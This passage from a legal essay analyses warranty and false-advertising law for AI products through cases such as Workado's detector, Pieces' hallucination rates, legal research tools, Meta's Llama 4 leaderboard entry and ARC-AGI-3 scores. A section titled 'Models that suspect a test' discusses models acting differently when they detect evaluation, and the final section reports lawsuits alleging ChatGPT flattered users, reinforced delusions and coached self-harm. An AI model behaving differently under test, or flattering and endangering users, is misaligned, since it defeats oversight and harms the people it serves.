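| UK business, under UK law | Implied terms, if excluding them is unreasonable | Unclear whether online access counts as goods |
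| UK consumer paying for digital content | Satisfactory quality, fitness and description | Free content usually not covered |
| EU consumer paying with money or data | Conformity with the contract and with reasonable expectations | Consumer may separately accept a specific shortcoming |
| Australian small business spending under A$100,000 | Fitness for a disclosed purpose | Supplier may be able to limit the remedy |
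| Anyone downloading free weights | Usually none | No sale |

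## Advertised accuracy: an AI-text detector, a hospital summariser and legal research tools

Disclaimers have the least effect on specific promises of fact, and an accuracy rate is among the most specific promises made about AI. "98 per cent accurate" is a factual claim, not puffery, because anyone with enough test data can check it. But the figure comes from one set of examples, and the buyer's own work may be quite different.

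### A detector trained on research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Its customers were mostly marketers, students and other writers, and an unlimited plan cost $49 a month. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceptive advertising. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes Workado's website as promising 98.3 per cent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other AI systems, and describing the detector as "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

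Workado used, without further training, a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and posted on a public website as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. Workado took its 98.3 per cent accuracy figure from the academic results. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students recorded was 74.5 per cent, and the model recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

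The FTC remarked that a marketer using the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss". That is a fair description of the marketer's use, but it understates the detector's overall performance. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model must have classified about 96 per cent of the human writing correctly, compared with half for a coin toss. A professor who is afraid of accusing an innocent student cares mostly about the 96 per cent. A marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be recognised needs the 53 per cent, because the tool would pass nearly half of that copy as human. Even a correctly reported overall accuracy rate can therefore hide the number that a particular buyer needs.

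The students had done most of what a buyer could ask of a developer. They named the model after its purpose, tested it outside that purpose and published the poor results. Workado, the downstream builder, left those results out. Under the law of sale, Workado would be liable for the model, as Hill was for the herring meal, and it could hardly blame the students, who had given the model away and disclosed its weaknesses.

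### What the FTC had to prove and what a customer would

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), which lasts 20 years, the company may not advertise how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It must keep its test data and any documents explaining why those data are appropriate "given the expected use cases". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Workado paid no refunds but had to email its subscribers about the settlement, using a prescribed text that ends with the hope that they will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

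The same analysis describes the model as incapable of 98 per cent accuracy "for its intended purpose", which sounds like the fitness warranty. The FTC's charge, however, was that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it at the time. On the second ground, the FTC could have won without establishing how accurate the detector was. Even if the tool had happened to be 98 per cent accurate on marketing copy, advertising that figure without evidence would still have been unlawful.

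A customer suing for breach of an express warranty would have to prove that the detector was less accurate than advertised and that the accuracy claim was part of the bargain. If the customer proved both, the seller could not defend itself by showing that it had good evidence for the claim, just as the dairy in Frost could not rely on its precautions. A company that tested its product thoroughly and advertised the result in good faith could therefore satisfy the FTC and still breach a warranty if the version it delivered performed worse.

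Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so customers get money from such a case only if the agency obtains it for them. Buyers can bring a warranty claim themselves and ask for the difference in value between the product promised and the product delivered, plus foreseeable losses. Workado offered its paid plan for about a year, so the difference in value would be less than $600 even for a customer who subscribed throughout and got nothing of value. Suing would make sense only for a large group of subscribers, or for someone with a bigger loss, such as a copywriter whose client cancelled a contract over undisclosed AI text. Either would also have to persuade a court that an online subscription is a sale of goods, or that the same promise binds the seller of a service.

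Any standard of fitness would sensibly include the duty to keep records of why the test data suit the expected uses. This duty is easy to apply to a product with one job. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could not keep such records for every use its customers might find, but it could for the uses it recommends.

### One serious error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used its products, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system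 presents as fact, such as a mention of an operation the patient never had.

Healthcare Dive reports that the Texas attorney general called these figures "likely inaccurate" and thought they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 but denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The FTC could cite the students' own tests, but Texas offered no competing figure, so the public has no measured rate to compare with the one Pieces advertised.

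A rate this low is very hard to establish. If it counts summaries that contain a critical error, reviewers would have to compare about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with the patients' records and find no critical errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces might have used software for most of the checking, but then its figure would depend on how many errors the software missed.

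The rate also depends on what counts as critical. Pieces told HIPAA Journal, a news site on health privacy, that the industry has no common classification of hallucinations. The lack of a standard is a reasonable defence to a charge of lying, but it is also a reason to explain the figure, since a company can lower its rate by defining "critical" more narrowly, without improving its product.

Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its products' performance, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and what its known limitations are, including risks to patients. It must disclose known misuses that make errors or harm more likely. These duties last five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end them after one.

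Pieces paid nothing. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the state's deceptive practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, the attorney general could also have made repaying customers a condition of settling. Some buyers can sue under the same law, but not businesses with assets of $25 million or more, so a large hospital would normally have to rely on its contract.

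If the advertised rate became part of that contract, the hospital would have a good claim, because such a low rate is much easier to disprove than to prove. A hospital that checked 10,000 summaries should expect an average of 0.1 critical errors. If it found three, the chance of finding at least that many at the advertised rate would be about one in 6,500. The parties could still argue about whether the errors were critical, but the disclosures would help by defining the term in advance. They would also help Pieces, since a hospital that ignored a disclosed limitation could hardly claim to have relied on the company's judgment about it. What the hospital could recover would depend on any liability cap, but it might include part of the subscription price and the cost of rechecking its records.

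### Testing "hallucination-free" legal research

American courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented. Companies that sell legal research tools offered retrieval-augmented generation as a solution. The tool searches a legal database, then gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the user's question, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory alone. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

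Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in the spring of 2024, with GPT-4 for comparison. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise, such as that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

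The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it said anything false or cited a source that did not support what it said. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85 per cent of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
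|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, so the technique did help. Westlaw's rate looks worse partly because its answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

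Many of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the sources. One answer from Westlaw's tool had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case decided by another judge.

### How the companies replied

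In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis said that a "linked" citation is one the user can open and review, and that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. On this reading, the company promised only that the linked cases exist, so the answer about Judge Wilgarten was consistent with the promise. Magesh and colleagues replied, in effect, that by that standard a tool that cited Brown v. Board of Education in answer to every question would also be "hallucination-free". A lawyer reading the advertisement would surely expect the citations to be relevant to the answer. But the word "linked" gives LexisNexis a respectable argument, and a buyer who wanted more than an assurance that the cases exist would have been wise to get a broader promise in writing.

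Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one of its tools, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practice guides rather than the cases themselves. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* explains that the company designed the tool to decline questions outside that library. This is an argument about fitness for purpose, and it is a good answer to the tool's 62 per cent incomplete rate. It is a weaker answer to the 17 per cent of cases in which the tool gave a wrong or badly supported answer when it should have declined.

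The researchers had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the more suitable Westlaw tool, and the company had refused. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly objected that they had criticised an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations in the Westlaw tool without testing it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the one the company had called unsuitable.

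Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy "based on how our customers use it". It said that two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. It also suggested that the study included kinds of question its customers rarely ask. Both sets of figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But only the company knows what its customers ask, and it gave no breakdown of its test questions. A law firm considering the 90 per cent figure therefore had less information than Workado's customers, who could at least have looked up the students' results.

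These rates describe products from 2024, which the companies have since changed. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a test on 200 American legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialised tools and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another, and that AI now did better than lawyers researching by traditional methods. A general-purpose product could therefore already compete with specialised ones. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters do not appear in the results. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. If companies can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the industry's products perform.

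### Did the marketing create a warranty?

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, replaced a lawyer who had trusted one of these tools too much, and refused to pay him for the appeal. The court had appointed the lawyer, Steven Howe, to represent John Farris in an appeal against his prison sentence, and Howe had used CoCounsel to draft the briefs. LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*, a summary by a Kentucky insurer of lawyers, explains that the cases in the briefs were real but some of the quotations were not. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court also pointed out that Farris would have to wait longer for a decision.

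Thomson Reuters was not a party to any proceeding over the briefs, but *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that the company should be liable in cases like this under both product liability and warranty law. On product liability, the paper argues that using a system that can make things up is a design defect when a feasible alternative cannot, and that vendors fail to warn users. On warranty, it argues that marketing a tool as reliable creates an express warranty under section 2-313 of the UCC, and that section 2-316 prevents the terms of service from disclaiming it.

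The first step is sound if the marketing was specific enough. General praise of a tool's reliability may be only puffery, but "does not make up facts" describes how the product behaves, and an invented quotation contradicts it. The exact wording also matters. A promise like LexisNexis's, as the company interprets it, would not cover what happened to Howe, because the cases he cited existed.

The second step goes too far, because the parol evidence rule may stop a law firm from relying on a 2023 advertisement if its subscription agreement has a clause stating that it is the complete agreement. The seller's warnings matter too. Thomson Reuters displays a notice in its Westlaw research tool that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". A court could read that notice together with a claim to "avoid" hallucinations as a promise that they will be uncommon, but it could not easily read a claim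 that the tool never makes anything up in the same way.

Austin Litle and colleagues also rely on decisions that treat mass-produced reference works for professionals, such as aeronautical charts, as products. Those are tort cases, and they do not show that a subscription to a research tool is a sale of goods.

Deception law would avoid some of these difficulties. The FTC would not need to show that Howe had read the advertisement, and it could ask the vendor for its evidence. A competitor could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. Customers could not, although Magesh and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the Supreme Court limited these claims in Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) to businesses whose own sales or reputation have suffered. If LexisNexis sued Thomson Reuters and won, it would recover its own losses and Howe would get nothing.

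A warranty would also do little for Farris, who lost the most but wasn't the buyer. In most states, the UCC extends a seller's warranty to people outside the contract only when they suffer physical injury. If Howe was the buyer, he could claim his lost fee, but Thomson Reuters would answer that he could have prevented the loss by opening the cases and looking for the quotations, which is among the most basic things a lawyer does before filing a brief. Austin Litle and colleagues would reduce his damages for failing to check, but that is a rule of tort law, and the UCC's bar on preventable losses is stricter.

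Howe would still have a claim for the difference in value between the tool promised and the tool delivered, which could be a large part of the price. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a lawyer who has to verify every statement and citation loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

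## Benchmark scores as promises: the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Workado took its accuracy figure from the wrong kind of text, but it did sell the model that the students had tested. In April 2025, Meta promoted a new general-purpose AI model using a different version's score.

On 5 April Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's launch announcement, called Maverick's performance the best in its class for the cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also known at the time as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings much like those used in chess. If one model is rated 100 points above another, voters should prefer its answers about 64 per cent of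 the time.

The experimental version took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed it was the version they could download, then noticed that the released model lacked its lively style. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

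LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

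In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by AINews, Meta defended itself by saying it had experimented with "a chat optimized version" that "also performs well on LM Arena". Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download.

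### Did the goods match the sample?

Under section 2-313 of the UCC, if a sample or model (a specimen, such as the sofa in a showroom) becomes part of the basis of the bargain, the seller promises that all the goods will conform to it. The UCC's drafters presumed that a sample drawn from goods already in stock describes those goods, unless the seller unmistakably denies it. The presumption is weaker when the seller shows a specimen of goods not yet on hand.

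Meta gave Maverick away, so people who downloaded it had no sale to rely on. Suppose instead that a hosting company charges the furniture shop for access to Maverick and quotes the 1417 rating on its order form, and that a court applies the law of sale.

The host would say that the statement was true, since an experimental chat version did score 1417. LexisNexis used a similar defence when it explained what it meant by "linked" citations. The defence works less well against a claim based on a warranty by sample, because the shop has to show that the seller presented the experimental version as a sample of the product and that the product did not match it, not that anyone said anything false.

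The shop has the better argument on both points. The host put the rating on the order form only to sell Maverick. A buyer could learn from the word "experimental" that the tested version was a trial, but not that the version on sale would do much worse, so the word is hardly an unmistakable denial. The released version also existed by then, and the host could have waited a few days for its rating. On the second point, the fall from second place to 32nd is strong evidence that the version on sale did not match the tested one in how much voters like the answers, which is the one quality the leaderboard measures.

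*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) has almost the same title as Meta's announcement, but it is an independent survey of the models. It treats the 1417 rating as a marketing claim and separates it from the test results in Meta's model report. That distinction is sensible for a researcher, but a court would not make it, because a precise number in an advertisement can create an express warranty as easily as a number in a table.

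The released version may be just as useful to the shop as the leaderboard entry, because customers asking about the returns policy may prefer short answers without emoticons. A company selling a chatty companion app would have lost more from the difference.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

The experimental version was one of many. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million LMArena contests and found that the site let companies test several versions under anonymous names and publish the rating of only one. In the run-up to the Llama 4 release, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, and they say they began the study because they were frustrated with how LMArena had treated one of those models.

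Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result, because every rating is partly luck and the highest was probably luckier than most. When Cohere entered the same model twice, one copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four rival models between them. In a reply to the paper, Arena (formerly LMArena) objected that the two margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which rating to publish can benefit from noise. The lower rating had a margin of about 21 points either way, and with that margin the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

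The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures are inconsistent. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. With an 11-point lead, voters prefer the leading model less than 52 per cent of the time, a difference no buyer would notice.

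But some of the variation is real. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If the first was really better, choosing it was good product development, and Arena is right that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the buyer benefits only if the company sells the version it chose. In its first response to the paper, as quoted by Willison, Arena said, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." That is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry a few weeks earlier.

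Arena has since proposed that if a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the rating be marked provisional until 2,000 new votes are cast after the release. This would correct the leaderboard but not an advertisement that quotes the first rating, so a buyer needs to know how many versions the developer tried. The UCC's drafters say that good faith requires a seller to draw a sample fairly. A grain merchant who takes 27 handfuls from a sack and shows the customer the best one has not drawn it fairly.

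A developer can also improve a score by training for the test. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share of LMArena conversations rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark of similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure the effect on a rating based on human votes. The experiment still shows that training can double a model's score on one benchmark with little benefit on other tasks.

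### One model, 70 and 100 per cent

Even when a developer sells exactly the model it tested, the score may depend on how the testers ran it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent. The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

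The difference lay in the test configuration, meaning the exact model version, settings, tools and prompts behind a score. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, described the two setups when it tested an earlier model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both use a harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

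Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores of the later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

A buyer would choose Claude from the first column alone, but GPT-6.2 Astra from the headline about 100 per cent. Reasoning effort can also affect the results. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, and the cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored at least 98 per cent at both levels.

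Astra's higher score belongs to the combination of the model and its harness, the software around it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness alone, but a harness cannot solve a puzzle by itself, however much information it stores. A buyer needs to know whether the same combination is on sale.

In this respect OpenAI's score is much better evidence than Meta's. Months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the adapter's two main features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, as settings in the company's own programming interface. A builder who turns them on gets something close to what ARC Prize tested, so the higher score is the better guide for that builder. The lower score is a better guide for a builder whose software sends each request separately,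 perhaps because it switches between several developers' models. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9 per cent figure when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). A buyer who saw only that figure could not have known that it depended on the setup.

### Missing settings in independent studies

Independent research, which a cautious buyer might consult instead of the developer's figures, often leaves out the same details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. Of the full-text papers on such models, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether this mode was on.

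The missing details tend to make models look worse than they are. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and about half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is uncertain, partly because the auditors had to estimate so many test dates. On the capability index they used, the median lag was 10.45 points overall but only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model the index covers.

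Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small disadvantages compound. If nine aspects of a test each reduce a model's performance by 5 per cent, and the losses are independent, the model keeps only 63 per cent of its original performance. The same arithmetic applies to a buyer whose setup is slightly worse than the developer's in nine ways.

These findings concern academic papers, so they do not show that developers' model reports are equally vague. But they mean that in a dispute about fitness, a study that does not identify what it tested should carry little weight for either side. A developer should not lose because a cheaper model from the same family failed with its reasoning mode off, or win because a version the buyer never had did well.

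### When the buyer has bargained for a score

Suppose a developer sells the accounting firm a model for reading expense forms, and the order form states that the model "scores 90 per cent" on a benchmark of 500 forms. The figure is specific, the developer used it to sell this product, and it appears in the contract. A court would readily find that it was part of the basis of the bargain, particularly if the firm had compared several models' scores before choosing.

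The firm's position is weaker when the score is less closely tied to the contract. A complete-agreement clause may exclude a figure published in a press release, just as it may exclude a salesperson's email. A figure in a model report helps the firm only if the report counts as documentation under terms like OpenAI's. If the firm found the score on a leaderboard that the developer had never mentioned, the developer has made no statement about the score.

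The parties could still disagree about what the developer promised. The sensible reading of "scores 90 per cent" is that the model supplied will do about as well on the same kind of forms if someone tests it in the same way. On the narrowest reading, the sentence means only that some version of the model once read 450 forms correctly. That could be true even if the developer delivered something useless, and no business would pay for that assurance. The sensible reading would have covered the furniture shop's Llama 4 claim, and it does not require the developer to know anything about the accounting firm.

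"About as well" has a fairly precise meaning. If the 500 forms are a random selection from a much larger pool, the standard error of the 90 per cent score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.6 points, so the model's true accuracy on such forms is probably between 87.4 and 92.6 per cent. If the firm runs its own test on 500 other forms from the same pool, chance affects both results, and they could easily differ by 3.7 points. A result of 87 per cent could therefore easily be due to chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for 84 per cent.

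### From the benchmark to the buyer's work

The margin covers only sampling error, not differences between the benchmark's forms and the firm's. Suppose that all the forms in the benchmark are clean scans, but 30 per cent of the firm's are photographs of crumpled receipts, which the model reads correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The firm's overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60, or 81 per cent, which is far outside the margin of 2.6 points. The firm gets 19 errors in every 100 forms, rather than the 10 it expected from the score.

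A bigger benchmark would not have helped, because testing on 10,000 clean scans would shrink the margin of error to about 0.6 points but the firm would still get 81 per cent. The developer has probably kept its express promise, because the model reads clean scans as well as the developer said. The firm would need to rely on the fitness warranty for a claim about the crumpled receipts, and it would have to show that the developer had reason to know about them.

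Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why benchmark scores so often mislead in this way. People treat a score as a measurement of capability, when it is really an inference that depends on a theory of what capability is. Most benchmarks use the simplest theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. It treats each answer as the test-taker's true ability plus random error, so the errors cancel out and the average is the ability. For AI models, Jo and Wilson argue, a more realistic equation has several extra terms:

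observed result = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Adding questions to a benchmark reliably reduces only the random error. Testers normally use the same settings for every question, so any effect of those settings remains in the overall score. A benchmark also usually has only one wording of each question, and the same few people tend to write them all. A model that handles their style well may do worse with an office manager's hurried instructions. Testing several wordings of each question helps, though nobody can sample every way customers will phrase things.

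Other theories of capability can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. In one, hard questions count for more, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ratings. In another, capability is divided into skills that are estimated separately. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open models on eight tasks, including detecting sarcasm and recommending films. The models did badly at recommending films, which under one theory could be explained only as weak social reasoning. Under another theory, which treated knowledge of the world as a separate skill, the same answers produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

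The law of sale does not need to settle which theory is right. A promise that a model will read 90 per cent of clean scans correctly involves no theory, because anyone can count the errors. Problems arise when a developer goes beyond the count and claims an ability, such as "expert-level document understanding". A court might well dismiss that as puffery, so buyers may have fewer rights under the broader claim, even though it persuades more of them. Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are just quick tools for engineers, who need a simple number to guide their work. They answer that scores cause confusion when people use them outside their original setting, and an accounting firm that relies on a score to buy a model is using it very far from that setting.

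A general-purpose AI model makes the problem worse because each buyer has a different mix of tasks, and an average score over many subjects may not match any of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that in ordinary use GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to understand what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. Its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 showed that it could work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, which is a different skill from working out what an employee means by a vague request.

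### Models that suspect a test

Relying on a benchmark also means assuming that the model behaves the same way during a test as it does at work. However, some models generate text during tests saying that the task may be a test.

A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, and the suspicion matters more for some promises than others. A model that cannot read a crumpled receipt will not gain that ability by suspecting a test, although it might check its work more carefully. A promise about conduct is more vulnerable. The builder of the customs tool may want an assurance that the model will never file a declaration without a human's approval. If the model obeyed that rule in 1,000 tests but suspected a test nearly every time, the results provide little evidence of how it will behave in real use.

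Volkswagen deliberately built this defect into its diesel cars. Their software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI model could behave similarly without anyone at the developer intending it, but the seller's intent does not matter under the law of sale.

An old English rule on sales by sample applies well to this problem. In Drummond v Van Ingen (1887), merchants ordered cloth for coats to match a manufacturer's samples. The cloth matched, but its weave slipped, which made it unsuitable for coats. The samples had the same defect, which an ordinary inspection would not reveal, and the House of Lords still held the manufacturer liable. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods sold by sample must still be free of any defect that makes them unsatisfactory and that a reasonable examination of the sample would not reveal. By analogy, a developer should not escape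 liability for a model that performs badly at work by proving that it performs perfectly whenever somebody tests it. Records from supervised trials in real offices would be better evidence for both sides.

### What a model report should state

Jo and Wilson propose a short card on which evaluators explain what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether other theories would give the same result. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic papers. A buyer deciding whether to rely on a developer's score needs some of the same information and a few things that matter mainly in a sale. For each score, a model report should state:

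- the exact version tested, the date, and whether that version is the one on sale
- the settings, reasoning effort, tools and surrounding software, with a note of any that customers cannot use
- the prompts, and how much the score changed when the testers reworded them
- the number of questions, where they came from, and the margin of error
- separate results for each main kind of task, including the kinds that went badly
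- how many versions or attempts the developer tested, and how it chose the one it published
- whether the developer trained the model on the test questions or on similar material
- any sign that the model recognised the test
- which uses the developer thinks the score supports, and which it does not.

The separate results would help buyers most. The accounting firm knows that 30 per cent of its forms are crumpled receipts, and the developer knows, or can find out, that the model reads only 60 per cent of them correctly. Neither can work out the overall accuracy of 81 per cent alone. If the developer publishes the separate results, the firm can work out that figure before it signs, and it could hardly complain that it expected 90 per cent.

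The list would cause a problem if courts used it only against buyers. In Britain, a buyer's reliance on the seller's skill must be reasonable, so a developer could publish an impressive score, leave out the settings, and then argue that nobody should have relied on an incomplete report. Courts can avoid this by filling the gaps in the buyer's favour. If a developer gives a score without a configuration, the natural assumption is that it applies to the version on sale, with its default settings. On that reading, Meta's score of 1417 would have been a claim about the downloadable version of Maverick, and a claim of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 that omitted the settings would apply even to the builder who never found the two settings.

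## The 2026 lawsuits over the uses ChatGPT was marketed for

Sellers often advertise specific uses for a model, so buyers don't have to infer them from benchmark scores. OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT for running a farm, fixing a car and managing one's health. A seller that suggests a use can hardly claim not to have known the buyer's purpose. Several lawsuits in 2026 contrasted OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT with the answers it had allegedly given users.

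### What the states and Scott Winters allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

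The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. Arkansas's complaint accuses the company of selling the chatbot as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing about the risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Nebraska likewise says that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for minors (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children*). Iowa complains of missing warnings and restrictions (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

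The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists several of these laws. Nebraska also cites a statute on age-appropriate design, and Arkansas cites one on children's privacy. The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. None of the reported claims is for breach of warranty, which is unsurprising because the states are not suing as buyers and their own statutes give them stronger remedies. Arkansas, for example, wants $10,000 per violation and refunds for users. It also wants tests of OpenAI's most powerful models halted until independent monitors are satisfied with the safeguards.

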